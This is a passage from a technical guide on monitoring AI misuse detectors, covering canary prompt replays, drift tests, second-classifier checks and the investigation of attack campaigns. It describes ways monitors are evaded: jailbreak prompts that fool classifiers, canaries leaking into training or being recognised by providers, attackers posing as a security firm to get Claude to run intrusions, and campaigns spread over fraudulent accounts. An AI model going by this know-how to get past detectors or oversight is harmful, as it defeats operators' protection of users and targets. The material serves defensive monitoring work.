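These results also cast doubt on Duan's ranking of targets. Refusal-compliance was Duan's most stable target, with at most 12% of probes losing 5 points or more after fine-tuning. In this test, standard probes on the same kind of prompts lost 5 to 10 points on average. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, so a target that is stable under one update may not be stable under another. QLoRA was also no worse than LoRA overall when both used the same training task.

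The anchored probes kept the anchor activations from the original model. Recomputing them with the updated model would cancel any change that rotates all activations together. But this did not reliably help the six-layer probes and sometimes made them worse, so real updates evidently do more than rotate the activations.

Anchoring takes more compute because the detector compares each activation with every anchor. With 300 anchors, the probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 113 million operations per token instead of 377,000. That is still less than 2% of what a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs. The evidence on updates covers two small models and one collection of prompts, so an operator would still have to check an anchored probe after each release.

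### Building and replaying a canary set

Canary prompts are a fixed set of stored prompts that the operator replays regularly to check whether the model or probe has changed. (Some papers use "canary" for a second classifier that scores the same request, which is a different method.) A simple procedure has four steps.

1. Choose prompts whose correct labels people have agreed on, for instance 200 harmless ones, 100 borderline ones that score close to the detection threshold, and 100 harmful ones. They should cover the products, languages and prompt lengths that matter to the service.
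2. Replay the set several times at different hours. Store each prompt's average score together with the versions of the model, the probe and the serving software.
3. Replay the set once a day, and run it on every new release before that release receives live traffic.
4. Subtract each prompt's stored score from its new score, and examine the differences for the whole set and for each group.

If the detector also reads the model's reply, the operator should store a fixed reply with each prompt. Otherwise the model may word its answer differently each time, and the score will move for that reason alone.

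The operator should also keep canaries out of the live statistics. Replaying a hundred harmful prompts every hour would add up to 2,400 flags a day, more than twice the 1,000 that the hypothetical service in earlier examples normally produces.

Because the canary prompts never change, a change in their scores must come from the model, the probe or the pipeline that connects them, not from users. Comparing new scores with the original stored scores, as well as with the previous day's, reveals small changes that add up over time.

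### Comparing each prompt with itself

Prompts differ from one another far more than one prompt differs from itself a day later, so a paired comparison can detect much smaller changes. Take the probe's raw sum z and rescale it so that the scores of different prompts have a standard deviation of 1. After an update, the 400 canaries score 0.03 higher on average, and the 400 individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the mean change is

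0.2 / √400 = 0.01

so the rise is three standard errors, which chance would produce in either direction only about 0.3% of the time.

Now suppose the operator had scored 400 random prompts before the update and another 400 afterwards. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

√(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.07

and the same rise of 0.03 would be only 0.4 standard errors. To reach three standard errors, the operator would need 20,000 prompts in each sample.

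The raw sum z is better for this comparison than the squashed score, because changes in the harmless prompts would be almost invisible on the squashed scale. A rise of 0.1 in z moves a score of 0.5 to 0.525, but it moves a score of 0.01 only to 0.011.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The same overall rise of 0.03 could arise as follows.

| Group | Prompts | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
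| Harmless | 200 | +0.09 |
| Borderline | 100 | +0.06 |
| Harmful | 100 | −0.12 |
| All | 400 | +0.03 |

Here the probe has become worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the average score on the harmful prompts fell by more than six standard errors. From the average score for the whole set alone, the detector would seem to have become slightly stricter.

### Numerical noise between identical runs

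The same prompt can get slightly different scores on the same model. The company Thinking Machines attributes this mainly to varying server load, in an analysis quoted by Simon Willison. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on load, and batch size affects rounding in the model's calculations.

The repeated replays in step 2 measure this noise. Suppose the scores from identical runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.01 per prompt. Individual changes of 0.2 are then far too large to be noise, so the operator knows something has changed even if the average change is zero. The standard error of 0.01 in the worked example instead measures how much the average change would vary with other prompts of the same kinds. An operator who confuses these two measures may dismiss a real change because its average is small.

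All prompts in one replay may share some of the noise if they run on the same machine at the same time. Spreading the replay over a day and across many machines reduces this shared noise.

A permutation test can set the alarm threshold without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use one to detect whether a company has changed the model behind its public interface. They send the same prompt ten times on each of two occasions and record the model's probabilities for its first output token. They then repeatedly shuffle the 20 results into two random groups of ten and count how often these groups differ at least as much as the original ones. If this almost never happens, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

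### How many prompts are enough

Very few prompts are enough to detect a model change. Using only the letter "x" as a prompt, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues distinguished 290 slightly altered versions of five open models from the originals with an average ROC-AUC of 91.5%. A set of 100 algebra questions reached 87.8%. The kernel test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares whole samples of output text, reached 67.0% with 25 prompts. One prompt was enough because updates usually change all of a model's weights, and because probabilities carry more information than output text. Like probabilities, probe scores are continuous, so they should give an operator the same advantage.

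Outsiders who see only the model's output text need to choose their prompts more carefully. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the weights can change which word is more likely. Five such prompts with three samples each gave an ROC-AUC of about 90%. Adding prompts helped more than repeating them, since five prompts sampled ten times each did better than one prompt sampled 50 times. Borderline canaries work similarly, because a small shift in a score near the detection threshold can change the detector's decision.

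Silent changes seem to be fairly common. The 2025 study followed 189 public model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. The 2026 study found changes on 8 of 53 services in 23 days, and a provider's public changelog confirmed one. Neither study's method can distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and neither can canaries, so the operator has to compare the date of the change with its own release records.

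One canary prompt could reveal a model update, but the set needs several hundred to show whether the detector has become worse, for example by missing a tenth more of the harmful requests.

### Checking flags and ranks

An average change in scores matters to users only if it changes which requests the detector flags. Suppose the detector flagged 80 of the 100 harmful canaries before an update and flags 70 afterwards, with 12 prompts dropping below the threshold and two rising above it. If crossings in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. Comparing the two totals without pairing the prompts gives weaker evidence of a change, a difference of just 1.6 standard errors.

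A set of 200 harmless canaries is too small to measure the false-positive rate by counting flags. If the detector flags 0.05% of harmless requests, it will flag an average of 0.1 prompts in the set, and even a tenfold increase would raise that average to only one. The operator has to rely on the average change in the canaries' scores or count flags on live traffic instead.

Checking whether an update changed the order of the scores helps the operator choose a remedy. If the update adds 0.5 to every raw score, the detector will flag more requests, but the order stays the same, so raising the detection threshold by 0.5 restores the old decisions. If harmful prompts have fallen below harmless ones, changing the threshold won't restore the order, and the operator has to realign or retrain the probe. ROC-AUC on the canaries measures how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

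ROC-AUC also misses uniform shifts, because it depends only on the ranking of scores. Duan's results therefore show that quantisation usually preserves the ranking, but not that an old detection threshold remains correct. An operator should replay the canaries after quantisation too.

### Faults in part of the system

Some faults affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, the bugs went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

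If a similar fault disturbed a probe's scores and the service assigned requests to servers at random, about 64 of 400 canaries would reach a faulty server. A fault that lowered each of those scores by 0.5 would lower the average by only 0.08, but each of the 64 changes would be far larger than the noise of 0.01. Even a fault affecting 1% of requests would change the scores of about four canaries a day. The operator should look at the largest individual changes as well as the average, and record which server handled each prompt.

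Canaries also miss changes in parts of the system they don't pass through. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the Claude Code product caused the complaints, while the API and the model's weights were unaffected. Canaries sent straight to the model would have missed these changes. A product may add instructions to each request, which can alter the activations, so the operator should replay at least some canaries through every product.

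### Leaked and outdated prompts

Canaries stop being a fair test if they leak into training data. A team that retrains its probe on logged harmful requests may include the canaries by accident. The new probe could then classify all 100 canaries correctly and do worse on everything else. Nobody appears to have measured this for misuse probes. The nearest discussion is by Chauvin and colleagues, who point out that a provider could recognise monitoring prompts and answer them consistently, or return stored answers. A cache can also return stored answers by accident, and the canaries then keep their old scores even if the model changes.

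The operator can search the training data for the canaries before each training run, and turn off caching when replaying them. A reserve set of prompts, written to the same instructions but used only a few times a year, helps catch leaks the search misses. If the detector flags 95% of the regular harmful canaries but only 75% of those in the reserve set, the regular set has probably leaked.

A canary set also becomes outdated. New products and languages attract requests unlike any in the set, so a probe could fail on them while every canary's score stays level. Borderline prompts may become outdated fastest. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that near-tied prompts for one model were often near-tied for the same model at another provider, but had almost no tendency to be near-tied for a different model. Prompts that score close to the detection threshold may likewise move away from it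 after a major update, and the operator then has to find new ones. Replacing a tenth of the set each quarter keeps it current while leaving enough old prompts for long comparisons. Each new prompt needs baseline scores before it replaces an old one.

Even well-maintained canaries can't reveal a new attack, because they contain only attacks the operator already knew about and their scores don't depend on what attackers send.

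### Reading canaries and live scores together

Canaries are useful alongside a drift monitor, which reacts to changes in both users and the system, because canary scores don't depend on what users send.

| | Canary scores unchanged | Canary scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Live scores unchanged** | There is no sign of a change, but a disguised attack could still be under way. Keep labelling random requests. | The model, probe or pipeline has changed in a way that live traffic hides. Check the harmful canaries first. |
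| **Live scores changed** | The traffic has probably changed. Find out which products or users account for it, and read some of their requests. | The system has changed, and the traffic may have changed too. Repair or roll back, then compare live scores again. |

A change in canary scores without drift in live scores can be the most serious result in the table. If misuse makes up 0.1% of traffic, an update that ruins the scores of every harmful request barely moves the live distribution. The same update is easy to see in the canary scores because harmful prompts make up a quarter of the canary set.

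If the live scores change but the canary scores don't, the cause is a change in traffic, as long as the canary prompts cover the part of the system where the drift appeared. The team then doesn't need to search the release notes for a cause. The canary scores don't show whether the new requests are harmful, since an influx of security students and a wave of attacks could both produce this pattern.

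When the traffic and the model both change, the operator can separate their effects by scoring a sample of current requests with the old version of the model and probe. Suppose the detector used to flag 0.10% of requests and now flags 0.16%. If the old version flags 0.12% of current requests, the change in traffic accounts for 0.02 percentage points of the rise and the update accounts for the other 0.04. This requires a working copy of the old version, which most operators will keep for at least a few days after a release in case they need to roll back the update.

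## Recognising an attack campaign

Once canary prompts show that a change in traffic shifted the live scores, the operator has to find out who is sending the new requests. These requests may be part of a campaign, a set of related misuse attempts by one actor or group spread over many requests or accounts. They may also come from harmless new users whose scores look the same.

### Two causes with the same histogram

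The table compares two changes in traffic at the hypothetical service from earlier, which has three score bands. Counts are per 10,000 requests. In the first change, a campaign sends 100 requests, all with fairly high scores. In the second, a firm that tests its clients' network security signs up and sends 1,000 requests, most of them routine.

| Traffic | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 (flagged) |
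|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9,410 | 500 | 90 |
| Campaign, 100 requests | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary traffic beside it | 9,316 | 495 | 89 |
| **Total with the campaign** | 9,316 | 545 | 139 |
| Security firm, 1,000 requests | 847 | 95 | 58 |
| Ordinary traffic beside it | 8,469 | 450 | 81 |
| **Total with the firm** | 9,316 | 545 | 139 |

The two totals are identical, so a KS test, PSI or a chart of flag counts gives the same result for both. Finer bands wouldn't help. Let F_c be the score distribution of any campaign with a mixing rate π of up to 10%. Now imagine a harmless group ten times as large, in which nine requests in ten score like ordinary traffic and one in ten scores like the campaign. The live distribution is then

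(1 − 10π) F_ref + 10π (0.9 F_ref + 0.1 F_c) = (1 − π) F_ref + π F_c

which is exactly what the campaign would produce. Every campaign of this size has a harmless double, and no test on the score distribution can tell them apart, however many scores it uses.

Real attackers have posed as a cybersecurity firm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group that it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers tricked Claude by telling it that it was working for a cybersecurity company on defensive tests. A reviewer who read one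 of the attackers' requests by itself might have been deceived too.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) traces the discovery to "suspicious activity" that the company detected in mid-September 2025. This could mean classifier flags, unusual account behaviour or an outside tip, so the case is not evidence that score drift reveals campaigns. The full report attributes the work to Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse.

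### Testing activations in batches

A linear probe measures an activation along a single direction, so two requests can have the same score and very different activations. An operator who compares whole activations may therefore notice a new group of users that is not visible in the scores, and may learn what the group's requests have in common.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea to jailbreaks. It cites recent work in which automated attackers refined their prompts over many tries and got past even the strongest defences that check requests one at a time. The proposed test compares the model's activations on a batch of incoming prompts with its activations on a reference sample, which must contain no attacks. It returns a calibrated anomaly score and the features of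 the activations where the attack shows up. The operator doesn't have to describe the attack in advance.

On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The abstract doesn't give the share of attacks in each batch or the test's detection rate. The features separated direct jailbreak requests from "scaffolded" ones, and they split benign prompts the same way. They therefore seem to reflect, at least in part, how a prompt is built rather than whether its sender means harm. If scaffolded prompts suddenly become common, the operator knows which prompts to read but can't yet call them an attack.

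*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed figures for a test with a similar design. The test models f(x), the logarithm of the density ratio that WATCH uses to reweight its reference, so f is zero where the live and reference samples are equally dense. It builds f from a few bell-shaped bumps, five by default, each with its own position and height. During training, a bump with positive height moves towards live points and away from reference points, so it tends to settle where live data are over-represented. The bumps start wide, so that the search is broad at first, and narrow as training goes on. They also repel one another, so they don't all settle on the same anomaly.

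A model this flexible will find some difference between any two samples. Grosso and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold by simulation, as Leong did for the KS monitor. They repeated the whole procedure on 300 samples of anomaly-free data.

In one experiment, Grosso and colleagues mixed a language model's imitations of lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* into samples of 1,000 lines. When imitations made up 5% of the sample and the false-alarm rate was 5% per sample, the test detected nearly all of the contaminated samples, at least five times as many as any method they compared it with. The bumps also showed what was wrong, as one had settled on lines that opened with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that Dante never uses in the poem. A campaign that reuses a template could leave a similar trace, though nobody appears to have run this test on misuse traffic.

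Five per cent of traffic is still far more than most campaigns could reach on a large service. In a test on photographs with 1% anomalies, the method detected 46% of contaminated samples. An operator can raise the mixing rate by testing only the requests that score above a threshold. In the earlier example, 100 attack requests joined 100,000 ordinary ones, of which 2,000 scored above 0.5. If all the attacks also scored above 0.5, they would make up 4.8% of the requests above that threshold, compared with 0.1% of all requests. The operator must filter the reference in the same way, and the filter removes any attack that scores below the threshold.

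### Maximum mean discrepancy

One of the standard tests that Grosso and colleagues used for comparison is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether points in two samples lie closer to their own sample than to the other. It starts from a similarity between two activations x and y,

k(x, y) = exp( −|x − y|² / 2σ² )

which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly. A usual choice is the median distance between reference points. Then

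MMD² = (average k between pairs of reference points) + (average k between pairs of live points) − 2 × (average k between a reference point and a live point)

Suppose activations have two numbers, σ is 1, and the probe reads only the first number. The reference points are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the live points are (0, 3) and (0, 4). All four get the same score, so the KS statistic is zero. But the similarity is 0.61 within each sample and only 0.04 on average between them, which gives

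MMD² = 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.04 = 1.13

If both samples came from the same distribution, this estimate would be zero on average.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong applied MMD to the internal representations of the four classifiers from the KS experiment. The 120 test streams covered three kinds of change, and the monitor detected the change in every stream at the first full window of 100 requests. The false-alarm rates were 0% for ShieldGemma, 3.3% for both DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and 10% for Llama Guard. Leong used only 30 drift-free windows per classifier, so Llama Guard's 10% represents three false alarms, and its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

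The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that MMD can detect small campaigns. Leong tested only windows that began when the change did, so every request in the window came from the new source. If only a fraction π of requests come from that source, the true MMD² is π² times as large. With attacks at 1% of traffic, it falls to a ten-thousandth, and the operator needs roughly 10,000 times as many requests to distinguish it from chance. In the Dante test, where the share was 5%, MMD was among the methods that found at most about a fifth of the contaminated samples.

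MMD can also rise with any change of topic. A tax deadline, a new programming language or a popular film will change what people write about, and so change the model's activations. Leong did not test an influx of harmless prompts on a new subject, but it would probably cause the same alarm, because MMD does not measure harm.

To reduce this oversensitivity, *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes testing whether a new sample is substantively worse than the old one, rather than merely different. The test judges this by how many outliers each sample contains. An operator could use the same approach to ignore small changes in topic. But an outlier is only an unusual request, so the test could raise a false alarm over the first thousand users who write in Welsh and miss an attacker who copies the style of ordinary programmers.

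### When a second classifier disagrees

Some attacks lower the detector's own score. For example, 22 prompts fooled DeBERTa, and the monitor on its scores missed them in 38 of 40 streams. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for ordinary traffic. A monitor on Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 streams, each time because scores had risen. The streams reused the same few prompts, so these results show that the two classifiers can disagree sharply, but not how often monitoring a second classifier would help.

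A second-classifier check flags a request when two classifiers' scores for it differ by more than a set limit. Leong tested this on 49 attacks that DeBERTa scored as safe, using a limit that 5% of clean requests would exceed. The gap between DeBERTa and Llama Guard exceeded the limit for 37 of the attacks, but for only 6 of 49 controls that used the same prompts with random text in place of the attack. Llama Guard was therefore responding to more than strange-looking text. Comparing DeBERTa with Text-Moderation instead caught 46 attacks, although those two classifiers have the same architecture and size. Using both Llama Guard and Text-Moderation caught 48, and adding ShieldGemma caught no more.

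These rates are high, but on a service with a million requests a day, wrongly flagging 5% of clean requests means the check with Llama Guard would flag about 50,000 harmless ones. If 100 attacks had fooled the detector, the check would also flag about 76 of them, so a reviewer would have to read more than 600 requests to find each attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with a different rule for disagreement, caught 84% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 benign prompts. At that rate, it would still flag about 7,000 harmless requests a day, and the operator has to pay for a language model to read all the traffic.

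The check is far more useful after the operator has narrowed the search. If the 100 attacks all lie in a group of 2,000 suspicious requests, the check with Llama Guard flags about 95 harmless requests and 76 attacks, so nearly half of what the reviewers read is misuse.

An attacker may also try to fool both classifiers. In another of Leong's experiments, attackers with full access to two versions of a larger DeBERTa model fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially scored as unsafe. Outsiders rarely have such access to a company's detectors. None of 50 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa alone got past Llama Guard. Attackers who search by trial and error may be flagged many times before they succeed.

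### An order for the investigation

An investigation should begin with checks that are quick and involve no personal data. The operator rules out a system change by replaying canary prompts, reading the release log and confirming that the number of scored requests matches the number served. If all of these look normal, the change came from users, and the operator next needs to identify which ones.

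The team can look for the responsible segment by comparing flag counts for each product, language, region and prompt length with counts from the same hours in earlier weeks. *Failing Loudly* (2018) calls this step characterising the shift, treats it as a separate goal from detecting the shift, and suggests identifying the live samples that are over-represented. *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, a practitioner's guide on hamel.dev, describes one way to do so. The analyst trains a simple classifier to distinguish reference data from live data, then inspects which features it relies on. If it relies mostly on "came through the coding tool" and "longer than 5,000 words", the analyst can start by examining requests with those features.

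The guide's suggested cutoff, an ROC-AUC of at least 0.60, is too high for this purpose. Even a classifier that recognises every request from the new source can do no better than guess on the rest of the live traffic, so its ROC-AUC is

0.5 + π/2

The classifier's overall figure reaches 0.60 only when the new source makes up 20% of traffic. For the campaign in the table, at 1%, the best possible value is 0.505. The analyst should therefore use the classifier to sort live requests and look at the top of the list, whatever the overall figure. The list must contain only requests that the classifier did not train on, or the ranking may reflect only chance differences.

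The accounts behind a segment's flags may help explain the increase. In the table's example, both causes add 49 flags, but flags from four accounts opened yesterday present a very different case from flags from the staff of a firm with a verified contract. Campaigns can avoid such an obvious pattern by spreading their requests across many accounts, as a different kind of case shows. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation, here meaning collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. The companies used resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. One network held more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, according to The Hacker News (2026). If a network of that size sent 100,000 requests a day, each account would send five on average, which is unremarkable for any user. The requests stand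 out only after someone has linked the accounts.

TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude* lists what looked abnormal about the traffic: a high volume of queries on a narrow set of capabilities, very repetitive prompts, and coordinated behaviour by accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the company MiniMax, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch quickly, so a switch by one account is weak evidence of an attack, but it is stronger evidence when hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts switch in the same hour. These details of the campaigns come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

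To find repetitive prompts, the team can split each prompt into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs two prompts share by the number of distinct runs across the two. Two 40-word prompts that differ only in one word near the middle, such as the name of a target, have 36 runs each. Five runs in each prompt contain the changed word and the other 31 match, so the similarity is 31/41, or 0.76. Unrelated prompts usually score close to zero. An attacker can defeat this measure by paraphrasing, and distances between activations may work better in that case. Harmless software can also produce near-duplicates by wrapping every user's question in the same instructions, so the team should remove known templates before comparing prompts.

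None of these signs is conclusive, but several together can be stronger evidence than any one alone. The next table shows how the probability that a traffic shift comes from a campaign changes with each new finding, starting from an assumed 1 in 50. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

| Finding | How often campaigns show it | How often harmless groups show it | Probability of a campaign so far |
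|---|---|---|---|
| The change in scores | equally often | equally often | 2% |
| Most accounts opened in the same week | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| Near-duplicate prompts from many accounts | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| One payment card behind many names | 30% | 1% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that the findings are independent, which can be badly wrong. When a university course begins, dozens of students open accounts in the same week and paste in the same assignment. If 80% of harmless groups with new accounts also send near-duplicates, then near-duplicates are more common in those groups than in campaigns, and finding them lowers the probability of an attack from 9% to 7%. Before combining the signs, the investigator should ask what else could explain all of them.

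Labels come last because someone has to read what users wrote, but a few can distinguish the campaign from the security firm when the scores cannot. In the three-band example, 80 of the 90 flags in the reference traffic were correct. About 129 of the 139 flags (93%) would be correct with the campaign, compared with about 72 (52%) with the security firm. Among 20 flagged requests chosen at random, reviewers should therefore find about 19 cases of misuse with the campaign and about ten with the security firm.

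The reviewers need context to label requests correctly. Someone who claims to be testing a client's network may be telling the truth, and other requests from the same account may show whether the supposed client has agreed to the test. The reviewers should also label some unflagged requests from the segment to look for misuse that the detector missed.

### Privacy and mistaken suspicion

Most people whose accounts the team examines will have done nothing wrong. If one investigation in 50 finds a campaign, and each covers 300 accounts, the team examines about 14,700 legitimate users' accounts for every campaign it finds. The check on payment details is the most informative in the table and among the most intrusive, since it can reveal who works with whom. Prompts may contain medical questions, legal problems or a company's unpublished code.

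The operator can limit the exposure of users' data by starting with counts by product and language, which don't identify anyone. Many investigations can stop there, for example when the new traffic comes from a customer who announced a launch. Otherwise, the operator needs account records only for the traffic that is still unexplained, and the text of prompts only for a small sample. The operator can also restrict who sees the records and delete the links between accounts when the case closes.

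Acting too early harms people directly. An operator who closed accounts at 38% in the table would be wrong about six times in ten. The users who wrongly lost access would tend to be new to the service or use it unusually, since those are the users who cause drift. They could be students, speakers of a newly added language, or security staff whose work requires them to ask about attacks. A security team that loses access during an incident may be unable to protect its own network.

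Bans can also harm legitimate users more than they harm attackers. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that when it bans one account in a reseller's network, "a new one takes its place." A student or a small firm has no supply of replacement accounts. SecurityBrief UK reports that the same network mixed its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Closing all its accounts would therefore cut off those customers too.

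While the evidence is weak, the operator can send the segment's requests to a stronger classifier, which may delay some replies but locks nobody out. If the labelled sample shows misuse, the operator can suspend the accounts responsible and offer an appeal. If it shows that the group is harmless, the operator should add the group's traffic to the reference, or the same users will keep setting off the alarm.
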